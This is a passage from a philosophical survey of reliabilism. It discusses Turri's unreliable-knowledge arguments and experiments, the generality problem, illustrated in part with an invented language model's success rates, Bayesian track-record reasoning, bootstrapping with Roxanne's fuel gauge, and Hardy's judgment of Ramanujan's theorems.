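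Greco can still deny that they know, because he separately requires that a known belief come from dispositions the person shows when trying to believe the truth. If Casper normally stops trusting things that keep failing his tests, his continued trust in his clairvoyance doesn't come from such dispositions. The same is true of Maud if she normally accepts good scientific evidence. But someone who has always ignored failed tests and scientific evidence, while sincerely trying to believe the truth, might meet this condition. To deny that this person knows, Greco would need his requirement that abilities respond to counterevidence.

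Riggs and Sosa would fault Casper and Maud for much the same reason, though the two have different evidence. Casper is like a hunter who has seemed to miss with every practice arrow, and Maud is like a hunter whom experts have told that no arrow can travel as far as the target. Neither hunter should take the shot, even if the arrow would hit.

### Achievements that usually fail

So far, the believers who might deserve credit have had a source that is usually right. Greco and Sosa both require this. Turri argues in *Unreliable Knowledge* that this requirement is mistaken and that people can gain knowledge from abilities that fail most of the time.

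Turri first argues that knowledge is an achievement, and that achievements do not require reliable abilities. Ted Williams, whom Turri considers the best hitter in baseball history, got a hit only about four times in ten even in his best year. Alexander Ovechkin scored more goals than anyone else in the National Hockey League between 2005 and 2010, but only about one in eight of his shots went in (269 of 2,159). A baby's first two steps are an achievement even though the baby falls over most of the time. None of these successes is just luck, because each shows a real ability, even if a weak one. Turri concludes that we should expect knowledge not to require reliable abilities either, unless someone gives a special reason why it is different.

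In *Reliable Knowledge*, Dixon objects that some achievements require reliability. Nobody can win an archery tournament without hitting the target regularly, or achieve 90% accuracy without being accurate 90% of the time. Dixon says that Turri is wrong if he means that no achievement requires reliability, and that if he means only that some do not, he has not shown that knowledge is one of these. Turri had replied to a similar objection by saying that his claim describes what is typical of achievements, as "humans don't have eleven fingers" describes what is typical of humans. Dixon doubts that a few sporting examples show what is typical.

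Sosa's hunter suggests a more specific reason for treating knowledge differently. Ovechkin can't score without shooting, and a missed shot usually costs his team little, so a shot with one chance in eight can be well worth taking. Someone who is unsure what to believe can suspend judgment, and a false belief does cost something. *Risk Sensitive Credit* proposes that we should believe something only if this has a higher expected value than withholding belief. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false belief is worth −1, and suspending judgment is worth 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected value of believing is

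*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.5. At a probability of 0.3, believing is worth −0.4. Believing at that probability would be worthwhile only if a true belief were more than 2.3 times as good as a false belief is bad. That may sometimes be so, but then the case for believing depends on unusual values, which is not how we normally think about knowledge.

This argument is about when we should believe something, so it does not refute Lasonen-Aarnio's view that people can know things they should not believe. But it explains why athletes can deserve great credit for abilities that usually fail, while we hesitate to say the same about believers.

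### Diagnosis by the best explanation

Turri's second argument concerns inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Suppose one hypothesis has a 49% chance of being true, and 51 rivals have a 1% chance each. The first is by far the best explanation, but it is more likely to be false than true. Turri thinks it is reasonable to accept this hypothesis, and that if it is true, we could know that it is through this inference.

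Turri's main example is Gregory House, the brilliant doctor in the television series *House*. In a typical episode, House diagnoses a mysterious illness, the treatment fails, and he keeps trying with the new information until he gets it right and saves the patient. Most of his diagnoses are therefore wrong. Turri thinks House still knows what the patient has when he finally gets it right, and that millions of viewers find nothing incoherent in this.

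Dixon agrees that House has a remarkable ability, but describes it as the ability to think of hypotheses worth testing. On Dixon's view, House doesn't know that his last diagnosis is correct until the treatment works or a reliable test confirms it, and by then his knowledge no longer rests on an unreliable method. Dixon compares him to Jessica, who is legally blind without her glasses but can identify 25% of blurred pictures, while people with similar eyesight identify 5%. She looks at a reddish-orange blur and says it is an orange, then the sun, then a piece of Lego. Each time, someone tells her why she is wrong. Finally she says it is a basketball. She is right, but nobody has told her so yet, and Dixon thinks she clearly doesn't know it.

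Dixon also describes Ashley, a professional singer, in case 25% seems too low or Jessica's poor eyesight affects our judgment. Ashley can name a single piano note by ear almost 50% of the time, and she is never more than a semitone out. She hears a D flat and correctly says so. Dixon again thinks that she doesn't know it is a D flat until someone confirms it, and that only her unreliability could explain this.

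Perhaps Ashley lacks knowledge because she has reason to distrust her answers, and not because she is unreliable. She has practised for years and presumably knows that she is often wrong, so her track record is evidence against each answer she gives. To test this explanation, we could imagine that she had never found out whether any of her answers were right. Many people would probably still deny that she knew the note, but the case is less clear. Turri could use this explanation to defend the baby's equivalent in knowledge, a beginner with no track record. It would not help him with House, who says himself that he is only "almost always *eventually* right".

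Turri proposes to replace the usual requirement of reliability with ecumenical reliabilism, on which knowledge must come from an ability that is either usually right or trustworthy, meaning that it is appropriate to rely on it. Suppose a patient could have any of 100 diseases. A doctor who picks the right one 30% of the time does much better than chance, and if no other doctor manages even 15%, it is sensible to trust her.

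It is sensible to consult her, but we can do that, and even start the treatment she recommends, without believing her diagnosis, just as Riggs's tourist can walk east without believing that the tower is there. Similarly, a baseball manager who sends Williams to bat relies on him but need not believe that he will get a hit. A source is worth using if it is the best available, but that alone doesn't make its output worth believing.

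### What people say about unreliable knowledge

Reliabilists have often claimed that their theory fits common sense. In *A New Paradigm for Epistemology*, Turri tests this claim by studying what people ordinarily call knowledge. In nine online experiments, a total of 1,262 participants read short stories and answered questions about them. The results support his own theory, abilism, which holds that knowledge is true belief that manifests the person's cognitive ability, whether or not that ability is reliable.

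In several of the stories, a man called Alvin forms a true belief. Some participants learn that he is very reliable, and others learn that he is very unreliable. They then choose whether he "knows" or "only thinks" that it is true. The percentages who chose "knows" were as follows.

| How Alvin formed his belief | Unreliable Alvin | Reliable Alvin |
|---|---|---|
| Vision (10% or 90% of his visual beliefs are true) | 75% | 87% |
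| Reading (10% or 90% of his reading beliefs are true) | 74% | 74% |
| Memory of an errand (very unreliable or very reliable) | 86% | 88% |
| Memory of driving directions (very unreliable or very reliable) | 77% | 80% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the vision and errand stories, even participants who said that the unreliable Alvin knew tended to rate him as unreliable, so they had not simply overlooked his unreliability. When Alvin's belief was false, far fewer participants said that he knew, usually less than a quarter.

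Another story is about Carolyn, who can sometimes read words that appear on a screen for only 120 milliseconds. Most people get fewer than 1% of these words right, but Carolyn gets 30% in one version and 90% in another. She correctly reports the word "corn", and participants learn either that she was using her special ability or that she was guessing. Turri combined each participant's answer and confidence into a score from −6 (certain that she only thinks the word was "corn") to 6 (certain that she knows it was). When Carolyn used her ability, the average score was 3.0 in the 30% version and 4.1 in the 90% version, which was not a significant difference. When she guessed, the averages were −2.9 and −3.1.

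A further experiment with 226 participants used only the 30% version. About 70% said Carolyn knew the word when she had used her ability, but only about 15% did when she had guessed. Participants who thought she was right because of her ability were much more likely to say she knew. This is good evidence that people connect knowledge with credit, as Greco does, and that they care much less about reliability than he supposed. In the last experiment, participants tended to agree that Carolyn might have made a mistake if the screen had shown a different word, but they still said she knew the word it did show.

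The results affect Lackey's dilemma too. Turri cites other studies in which most participants said that people in Henry's position know they are looking at a barn. If those participants are right, a credit theory can have a standard low enough for both Morris and Henry to meet, and the dilemma disappears.

However, the stories don't specify how well the ability was working on the occasion described. Suppose that on 30 flashes out of 100 Carolyn sees the word clearly, and on the other 70 she sees nothing useful. She is right 30% of the time overall, but nearly always right when she sees the word clearly. A participant who reads that she was "exercising her special ability" could easily imagine one of the clear flashes. Likewise, the unreliable Alvin may have remembered the way to the pharmacy perfectly well this time, even if he usually forgets. Participants who imagined the stories this way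 were not saying that a source can give knowledge in conditions where it is usually wrong.

In the story about Alvin's vision, he reads that only 10% of his visual beliefs are true, and he believes it. But he used his eyes to read it, so if he accepts the result, he has a very strong reason to think that he misread it. On the orthodox view, this reason for distrust should prevent him from knowing the result, yet 75% of participants said that he knew it. They probably pictured a man reading a printout in the ordinary way, since they were also told that the results are accurate, and few people would stop to work out what the results imply about his reading. Their answers are therefore weaker support for Lasonen Aarnio than they seem.

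Turri points out that all of the stories concern perception and memory, and that people may judge differently when a conclusion comes from reasoning. House's diagnoses depend on reasoning, so the experiments do not show that most people would agree with Turri about House.

Abilism also offers little guidance on what other people should do with an unreliable person's answers. Suppose a colleague hears Carolyn say "corn" and knows only that she is right three times in ten. Carolyn may deserve credit for reading the word, but the colleague should think she is probably wrong. If Carolyn learned her own score, she would be in the same position, unless she could tell her clear flashes from the others.

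## Which process a track record belongs to

To decide whether to believe the next word Carolyn reports, her colleague has to choose which of her past answers to compare it with. The generality problem is that reliabilists face a similar choice about every belief, because the process that produces a belief fits many descriptions, each with its own success rate.

### Smith and the maple tree

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gives the standard example. Smith, who can tell common trees apart, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is plainly justified. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and these events belong to many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, judged a tree's species from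 the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. People who identify trees behind solid obstructions are usually wrong, because most solid obstructions block the view.

A track record is therefore always the record of a type of process. If someone had recorded how well people identify trees behind solid objects, the poor results would seem to be a reason to distrust Smith, even though she was looking through clear glass. The dispute about whether Dina was using vision or using vision while ignoring a warning involved the same problem.

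Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, because a theorist who picks the process type case by case can always get the desired verdict. The verdicts must be plausible. And the principle must not bring in another theory of justification under a different name, for example by allowing only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence".

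### Three success rates for one answer

Suppose that someone has tested a language model on 10,000 questions, with these invented results.

| Questions | Number asked | Number right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| Chemistry | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| Recently made compounds (part of chemistry) | 100 | 30 | 30% |

A user now asks for the boiling point of a solvent that chemists first made last month. The model answers correctly and the user believes it. If the user believes whatever the model outputs, the user will be right as often as the model is. If justification requires a success rate of at least 80%, the user is justified when we use the model's 85% rate for chemistry, but not when we use either of the other two rates. The choice of type also affects whether the user has a reason for distrust. Both rates are correct, but someone who has seen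 only the 85% rate has good reason to trust the answer, while someone who has seen only the 30% rate has good reason to doubt it.

### Everyday categories

Conee and Feldman object that Smith's belief falls under too many of the everyday types Goldman started from, such as perception, and that a single type can produce beliefs of very different quality. For example, a quick glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has.

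Mark Heller suggested in 1995 that context determines the type. This works in some cases. Jones might say that he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means. But when he remarks that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may have no type in mind, or the wrong one. If Smith glimpses a bird in poor light and names its species, Jones may think she is relying on the glimpse when she has recognized the bird's song. In the invented example, a manager choosing a general assistant might have the 70% figure in mind and a chemistry teacher the 85% figure, but it is hard to see how their thoughts could affect whether the user is justified.

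Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, expects people to agree on a type of process even when nobody has mentioned one. He relies on work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, who found that people prefer to classify objects at a middle or "basic" level, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair." The word "chair" implies that we can sit on the object, whereas "furniture" implies almost nothing about it and "kitchen chair" adds little. Olsson thinks that people would similarly describe someone in Smith's position as seeing a tree, and would agree that this is a reliable way to form beliefs.

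Martin Jönsson tested some of these assumptions in three experiments, reported in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). In two free-naming studies, participants supplied their own words for ways of forming beliefs, and their answers supported the existence of a basic level. In the third experiment, judgments of the reliability of basic-level processes correlated very strongly with judgments of whether the resulting beliefs were justified and counted as knowledge.

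These results may appear to conflict with Turri's experiments, in which Alvin's reliability made little difference, because Turri varied how well one man's vision worked, while Jönsson compared different kinds of process. People may trust vision in general and pay little attention to information about one person's eyesight. The correlation also doesn't show which judgment comes first, since people might call a process reliable because they already think the beliefs it produces are justified.

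The basic-level approach still has two problems. It groups an expert who recognizes a maple with a novice who guesses, since both are "seeing a tree." Olsson's rule for finding the basic level also assumes that the categories form a hierarchy, as types of furniture do. Jönsson found in *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes* (2015) that people converge on certain verbs for forming beliefs, but that these verbs are not so neatly organized.

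Goldman further objected that a process can switch between reliable and unreliable more than once as its description narrows. In his example, John sees someone and believes that she is Susan. Seeing is reliable, but seeing something partly hidden is not. Seeing someone whose body is partly hidden but whose face is visible is reliable again. Success rates in the chemistry example also rise and fall as the categories narrow. For such cases, Olsson's rule selects the broadest category with the same verdict, reliable or unreliable, as the narrowest. With a threshold of 80%, the narrowest category in the table, recently made compounds, is unreliable, and the broadest category with that verdict is all subjects, at 70%. With a threshold of 60%, the rule selects recently made compounds instead. The answer is unreliable either way, because the narrowest category always determines the verdict.

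Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and Parameters*, objects that the rule allows the narrowest category to contain just one case. The category would then be 100% reliable if the belief is true and 0% reliable if it is false. He adds that theories like Olsson's and Jönsson's aim to explain why people *judge* beliefs to be justified, and that these judgments may have little to do with which beliefs are actually justified.

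### A statistical rule

James Beebe proposed in 2004 that we should keep dividing a type of process as long as this changes its success rate. He starts with cases in which the same kind of mind solves the same kind of problem by the same procedure. If Smith identifies trees better in bright light, we consider only the cases in bright light. If she also does better close up, we narrow these to the close-up cases. The day of the week makes no difference, so we ignore it. The relevant type is the broadest one that is homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the proportion of true beliefs.

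In the chemistry example, we would first separate chemistry from other subjects and then recently made compounds from the rest of chemistry, which would leave us with the 30% figure. But Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the rule cannot stop there. It either selects no type or makes reliability the same as truth.

1. Suppose that the rule selects a type *T* for a true belief, and that some beliefs of type *T* are false, so that its success rate is below 100%.
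2. We can divide *T* into the cases that produced true beliefs and the cases that produced false ones.
3. The first group has a success rate of 100%, which differs from the rate for *T*.
4. *T* is therefore not homogeneous, so the rule could not have selected it.

Any type that the rule selects for a true belief must therefore have a success rate of 100%, so even a wishful thinker who happened to be right would be justified. By the same reasoning, any type it selects for a false belief must have a rate of 0%. (Strictly, an infinite type could include a few exceptions.) The rule would group the correct answer about the solvent with the 30 correct answers about new compounds, and would group the 70 wrong answers together.

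Dutant and Olsson then try two repairs to the rule. The first allows a type to be divided only if this takes the success rate across the threshold for reliability. The second requires a large change in the rate, such as 20 percentage points. Both fail because they still allow the correct answers about new compounds to be separated from the rest. That division raises the rate from 30% to 100%, a change of 70 points that crosses any threshold in between.

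A better repair is to forbid divisions that mention whether the belief is true. But suppose that Smith is bad at identifying trees and calls anything with fairly big leaves a maple. She will usually be right when there are maples nearby, so the rule would still separate those cases, and her belief might then count as reliable. The same could happen in the solvent case. Suppose that the model gives every new compound the boiling point of its best-known relative, and that the two happen to boil at the same temperature for 30 compounds out of 100. If we separate the compounds whose boiling points match, the model looks excellent, though it was only lucky in which compounds it was asked about.

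Restricting the rule to the categories that scientists use would probably exclude "near a maple tree". But scientists in different fields classify the same event differently, and a category that combines their classifications may not belong to any of those fields.

Dutant and Olsson also show that there can be more than one broadest homogeneous type. Suppose that Smith is wrong only when the light is dim and the tree is far away. If she sees a maple close up in bright light, both "in bright light" and "close up" qualify as broadest, unless we allow the broader type "in bright light or close up". This problem seems less serious. If two homogeneous types both contain her belief, and we may use each to subdivide the other, their overlap must have the same success rate as each of them, so both types give the same verdict.

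### Algorithms and parameters

Another approach defines the type by the details of how a belief came about. One version counts only cases with exactly the same causes inside the believer's mind, from experience to belief. Conee and Feldman reply that this is too narrow. Their example is a man who identifies elms by numerology. He counts the tiny notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves have that number of notches, the process never fails, so on this version he is as well justified as a botanist.

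Lyons tries to define types of process narrowly enough to distinguish good thinking from bad but broadly enough that each type has a meaningful success rate. Each type is defined by an algorithm and the values of its parameters. The algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. For example, looking up 7 times 8 in a table and adding 7 eight times are different algorithms that give the same answer. Parameters are general psychological variables that affect how the procedure runs over a wide range of inputs, such as the lighting, the person's attention, and how closely an object matches a remembered pattern. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the algorithm and the values of all the relevant parameters are the same.

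A difference in subject matter alone doesn't make a new type of process. Lyons expects that recognizing dogs and cats involves the same algorithm, because brain damage probably can't impair one ability without impairing the other. A variable counts as a parameter only if there are psychological laws about its effects. There are presumably no such laws about Tuesdays, or about true beliefs as such, so Lyons's types can't be divided in the way that ruined Beebe's rule.

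Smith's process type would be something like visual recognition of natural objects, in good light, with a certain degree of attention and a close match to a familiar pattern. A novice with only a vague memory of maples would have different parameter values. The glass matters only if it affects how Smith's visual system works, and nearby maples that she doesn't see make no difference. The numerologist's procedure would also go wrong on most other trees, so he is no longer as well justified as the botanist. But if Dina is so stubborn that the warning has no effect on her thinking, it cannot change her process, so Lyons would have to explain the warning's force in some other way.

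### The parameters of a language model

A language model produces text piece by piece, using much the same sequence of calculations for a question about a solvent as for a question about a treaty. If we treat this sequence as the algorithm, chemistry is only a difference in subject matter, and the algorithm alone gives a success rate of 70%. The difference between good and bad answers must therefore come mostly from the parameters.

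Plausible candidates include how much text about the subject was in the model's training data, how long the question is, and how randomly the model chooses words. A compound's newness would matter only indirectly, because there is usually little text about new compounds. Questions about minor medieval poets might have the same parameter values. If the model correctly answers 45% of all questions about subjects with so little training text, the figure for the solvent would be 45%, which is not in the table.

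The model may also use more than one algorithm. With the same calculations, it could be recalling a figure for an old compound and estimating a figure for a new compound from similar ones. Lyons's test for human brains applies here too, since researchers can disable parts of a network and see whether the model loses one ability and keeps the other.

The structure of Lyons's theory carries over fairly well to language models, but much of its content does not. He leaves cognitive psychology to identify the algorithms and the laws, and some of his parameters, such as mood and arousal, have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Someone would have to find out which regularities in a model's behaviour are general enough to count as laws. This matters for any attempt to extend reliabilism to machines, such as Durán's "computational reliabilism", which *Beyond Transparency* proposes as an externalist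 account of justification for algorithms.

The user's own process also matters. Lyons discusses an uncle who believes what he hears on Fox News. The relevant process type includes hearing, understanding and accepting what someone says. It includes the source being Fox News only if the uncle's feelings about the channel affect how readily he believes what he hears. Similarly, the solvent's newness is not part of the user's process if the user pays no attention to it. It could still affect how often the process succeeds, as part of the user's surroundings, but Lyons treats the choice of surroundings as a separate problem and does not try to solve it.

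### Which stretch of time counts

Even after settling the process type, we still have to decide which of its uses to count. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives the example of storm forecasting, which has improved with better instruments but may get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. We could count every forecast up to now, only those made around now, those from some fixed period, or all those up to some important date, perhaps in the future. We could also require that the overall record never fall below the reliability threshold.

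Suppose the model gets 30 out of 100 questions about new compounds right this year. Next year, after further training on papers about those compounds, it gets 85 of the same questions right. Over both years it is right on 115 out of 200, or 57.5%. If a process is reliable when it is right more than half the time, this year's answer about the solvent is unjustified on this year's figure but justified on the two-year figure. We could avoid this conflict by treating the retrained model as a new process, but then we would need a principle for deciding when a changed process counts as a new one.

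Frise argues that no choice of period works. If a process is right slightly less often than the threshold requires, one more true belief could make all the beliefs it produces justified. This is less troubling on a view like Lyons's, where the degree of justification matches the degree of reliability, because one belief among thousands would hardly change either.

Another of Frise's objections is harder to answer. We are confident that guesses are unjustified. If reliability depends on the whole past, we could infer from this that most guesses throughout history were false. But we cannot rule out, just by thinking about justification, that our distant ancestors guessed well by using information their senses picked up unconsciously. Lyons could perhaps reply that their guesses came from a different algorithm, but Frise thinks we could draw similar inferences about memory, testimony and other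 processes.

### Whether only reliabilists have the problem

Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem. Conee replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013) by describing a version specific to process reliabilism. The solvent example suggests that both are partly right. Anyone who uses a success rate as evidence must choose which cases to count, whatever theory of justification they hold. But evidentialists can let the choice depend on what the user knows. A user who knows that the solvent is new should give most weight to the 30% figure, while one who knows only that the question is about chemistry can reasonably use the 85% figure.

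This seems to be the right advice for both users. But a process reliabilist who adopts it as a theory of justification must explain why the two users' beliefs come from different types of process, even if both simply read the same answer and believed it. If the explanation is only that their evidence differs, it violates Conee and Feldman's third condition.

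## Past success weighed against knowledge of the mechanism

For a reliabilist, the language model's 85% success rate in chemistry would matter just as much if nobody had measured it. But someone deciding whether to trust a source, especially one they have reason to distrust, needs evidence that it is reliable, either from its track record or from its mechanism.

A track record is often reason enough to think a source is reliable, even without knowing how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Goldman's example of Geraldine, who makes more than 80% of her basketball shots. A friend who watches her can reasonably conclude that she has a reliable way of shooting, although he could not describe it in detail.

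### How a record can overcome distrust

Suppose a stranger offers to answer yes-or-no questions about birds. You think there is a 1% chance that he is an expert who is right 95% of the time, and a 99% chance that he is guessing and will be right 50% of the time. You ask ten questions, look up the answers, and find that he got them all right. Bayes' theorem tells you how far to change your mind. Multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to ten right answers, then divide the expert's result by the sum of the two:

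(0.01 × 0.95¹⁰) / (0.01 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.86

You should now be about 86% confident that he is an expert. The figure would have been 20% after five right answers and would be 99.97% after twenty. Each right answer multiplies the odds that he is an expert by 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.5), and each wrong answer divides them by 10. A mistake on the eleventh question would lower the probability to 38%.

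Although the calculation does not mention how the stranger knows about birds, beliefs about mechanisms affect the prior probabilities and the choice of hypotheses to compare. Maud, the clairvoyant, has apparently good scientific evidence that nobody could have her power, so suppose she puts the probability that she has it at one in a million. If guessing were the only alternative, 22 right answers in a row would still raise that probability above 50%. But there might also be one chance in a thousand that someone is secretly feeding her the answers, with the same 95% success rate. Each right answer supports both hypotheses equally against guessing, so the trick remains a thousand times as likely as clairvoyance however long her record becomes. Her answers would be worth trusting under either hypothesis, but if someone is feeding them to her, only until that person stops.

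Showing that a source hardly ever fails takes a much longer record. If its error rate is *e*, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level, this probability must be below 0.05, which takes 299 trials. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials, and one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299. The trials also have to be independent, and three hundred readings of a thermometer during one cold night are closer to a single trial.

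### Whether the next case is like the earlier ones

These calculations assume that the next case comes from the same range as the earlier ones, and you cannot tell from the record alone whether it does. The stranger might be an expert on European birds who guesses about all the others. If your ten questions were all about European birds, he would have done just as well as an expert on every bird, so you cannot tell from his answers which he is. They are little help if you now want to ask about a hummingbird.

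Knowing a source's mechanism can help us judge whether its past success will continue in new conditions. A mercury thermometer might be right on a thousand mornings between −20 and 10°C and still be useless at −45°C. Anyone who knows that it works by the expansion of liquid mercury, and that mercury freezes at about −39°C, can predict this failure. They can also see that the thermometer doesn't need to be tested again after someone paints the wall behind it.

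But a plausible account of a mechanism can leave out something important. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomized trial reported by Debra Echt and colleagues in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

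### Roxanne's fuel gauge

A track record is useful only if we can tell which outputs were right. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has no way of telling. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked whether it is. On Monday she sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right on Monday. She does the same every day, and eventually infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable.

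Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly all of them think Roxanne cannot justify her conclusion this way. But reliabilism seems to imply that she can. Briesen explains in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* that her eyesight, the gauge, deduction, and induction from a long record are all reliable. Each step therefore seems to give her a justified belief.

Bayes' theorem makes the fault easy to see. Roxanne gets her beliefs about the tank from the gauge, so they will agree with it whether or not it works. Each "success" therefore multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 1. If she had used a dipstick, a broken gauge would sometimes have disagreed with it. (The readings alone could tell her something, since a needle that jumps from empty to full on the motorway is probably faulty. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, removes this clue by having her brother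 drive the car or add fuel each day, so that no pattern of readings would be suspicious.)

### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same trouble affects any theory on which people can know things from a source before they know that the source is reliable. In his example, a father tells his son that a table in a shop is red. The boy asks whether it might be white with red lights shining on it. The father replies that it looks red, so it is red, and so it is not white with red lights shining on it. The reasoning is valid, but it should not reassure the boy. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes Cohen as finding it "very implausible" that he could come to know in this way that the lights are not red.

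The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives a second version that is closer to Roxanne's case. A man with reliable colour vision sees that the table is red, notes that this belief came from his colour vision, and concludes that his colour vision worked correctly. After enough repetitions, he seems to have excellent evidence that his colour vision is reliable, although he has never tested it.

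One remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, would leave them unable to know anything. They would have to learn that the source was reliable from some source, and would first need to know that *that* source was reliable too. Nobody has an endless supply of sources, so the reasoning would eventually become circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces this difficulty, the problem of the criterion, to the ancient sceptics. James Van Cleve concluded in 2003 that we have to choose between easy knowledge and scepticism, and he chose easy knowledge.

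### Replies for reliabilists

Hilary Kornblith replies that bootstrapping as a whole is an unreliable process, because it would give a broken gauge the same perfect record. Weatherson (2009), in *A Reductio for Reliabilism*, objects that a belief can be the last step of two processes at once, just as cooking the rice can be the last step in making both the rice and a meal of beans and rice. Roxanne's belief that the gauge has always been right is the last step of a long, unreliable process of testing a gauge against itself, and also of a short, reliable process of deduction from beliefs that reliabilism counts as justified. If every reliable process justifies its results and every unreliable one makes them unjustified, her belief is both justified and unjustified.

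Briesen is more hopeful about Kornblith's approach. Reliabilists need a principled way to choose process types anyway, and he thinks they can treat Roxanne as one more case that it has to handle correctly. But Weatherson's puzzle would remain even if every process had a settled type, because the puzzle is about which processes a single belief belongs to.

In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule called No Feedback. It applies when we infer intermediate beliefs from our premises and then infer a conclusion from those beliefs. Under this rule, the argument fails if it depends on the intermediate beliefs making the conclusion more probable than the premises alone would. Roxanne's premises are the readings, and her intermediate beliefs are about the tank. The readings alone give her little reason to think the gauge is reliable, so her argument fails under this rule.

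Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, derives this rule from conditionalization. If Roxanne starts on a Sunday, her confidence the next Saturday that the gauge is reliable should equal her confidence on Sunday that it would be reliable if it gave those readings. Her beliefs about the tank cannot raise that confidence. Reliabilists can then explain Roxanne's mistake as Beddor explained Dina's, by saying that she did not use the most reliable method available to her.

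However, Beddor's theory also includes a standard for justified starting credences, and the best ones match the proportions of truths across relevantly similar situations. If Roxanne's gauge works in nearly all of those situations, the best starting credence in its reliability is high. The theory therefore seems to let her be confident in the gauge before she has ever looked at it, even though it stops her from becoming confident by bootstrapping.

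Titelbaum objects to what he calls no-lose investigations. Roxanne can work out in advance that if the gauge is reliable, her procedure will justify her in thinking so, and that if it is not, she will find no evidence that it is unreliable. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he has not. Even if the tales are true, they cannot justify the king in believing that the jester is a ladies' man.

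In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) thinks that Roxanne goes wrong much earlier, when she first believes the gauge without any justification for thinking it reliable. He argues that the later steps are hard to fault, because if she is justified in believing both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can hardly suspend judgment about whether the reading is correct. His view is persuasive for fuel gauges, but requiring the same kind of justification for trusting eyesight and memory would bring back the problem of the criterion, unless people have some that does not come from using them.

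### Checks that could have gone the other way

This dispute matters less for someone who already has a reason to distrust the source. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a circular argument cannot restore trust in a source, because the reason for distrusting the source also counts against the argument's premises. Agnes therefore cannot answer her neighbour by reading the thermometer again. She needs an independent check that would probably have had a different result if the thermometer were broken.

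Asking the source about itself is not much better. Barnett describes Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, and the islander says yes. A knight or a knave would always say yes, and a fool would say it half the time. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the probability that the islander is a knight from 33% to 40%, and the probability that he is a knave by the same amount.

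Titelbaum complains that philosophers say very little about what makes a check "independent". Whether a check is independent seems to depend on the suspected fault. Comparing the gauge with the dipstick is a good test of the gauge but a poor test of Roxanne's eyesight, because she needs her eyes to read both. A second gauge connected to the same float in the tank would test the first gauge's needle well but not the float, because both gauges would be wrong if the float stuck.

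Some philosophers dispute any general ban on circular support. William Alston pointed out that we can test sense perception only by using more of it. He held that its track record can still justify us in believing it reliable, if it is in fact reliable. But he admitted that the same would be true of crystal-ball gazing, so we cannot use such a record to decide which of the two to trust. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that Weisberg's ban goes too far and that more modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. Neither objection lets Agnes answer her neighbour without an independent check.

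### Ramanujan's unproved theorems

The mathematician G. H. Hardy had to judge a distrusted source in January 1913, when he received a letter in Cambridge from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras. It contained about a hundred theorems with hardly any proofs. Hardy recognized some of them and proved others, sometimes with more trouble than he expected. Still others, including some about continued fractions, "defeated me completely", he recalled in a lecture published in 1937.

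Hardy concluded that even these must be true, because nobody could have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He also thought that great mathematicians were more common than frauds with such incredible skill. He was comparing rival explanations of the letter, as Maud has to compare clairvoyance with a trick. Yet in his reply to Ramanujan he insisted on seeing proofs.

Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's results came from "a process of mingled argument, intuition, and induction" that Ramanujan could not explain coherently. But Bruce Berndt, who edited Ramanujan's notebooks in five volumes between 1985 and 1998, worked through more than 3,000 results with the help of other mathematicians and found very few serious errors.

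The main exception was Ramanujan's work on prime numbers. He told Hardy that he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number, and that its error would generally stay small however large the number was. One version of the formula, which Bernhard Riemann had found earlier, is off by only 97 in counting the 5,761,455 primes below 100 million. But the error can exceed any limit if the number is large enough.

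Even a very long record can mislead here. Another well-known formula, the logarithmic integral, overestimates the number of primes in every case where anyone has counted them. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low, and mathematicians think the first exception has more than 300 digits.

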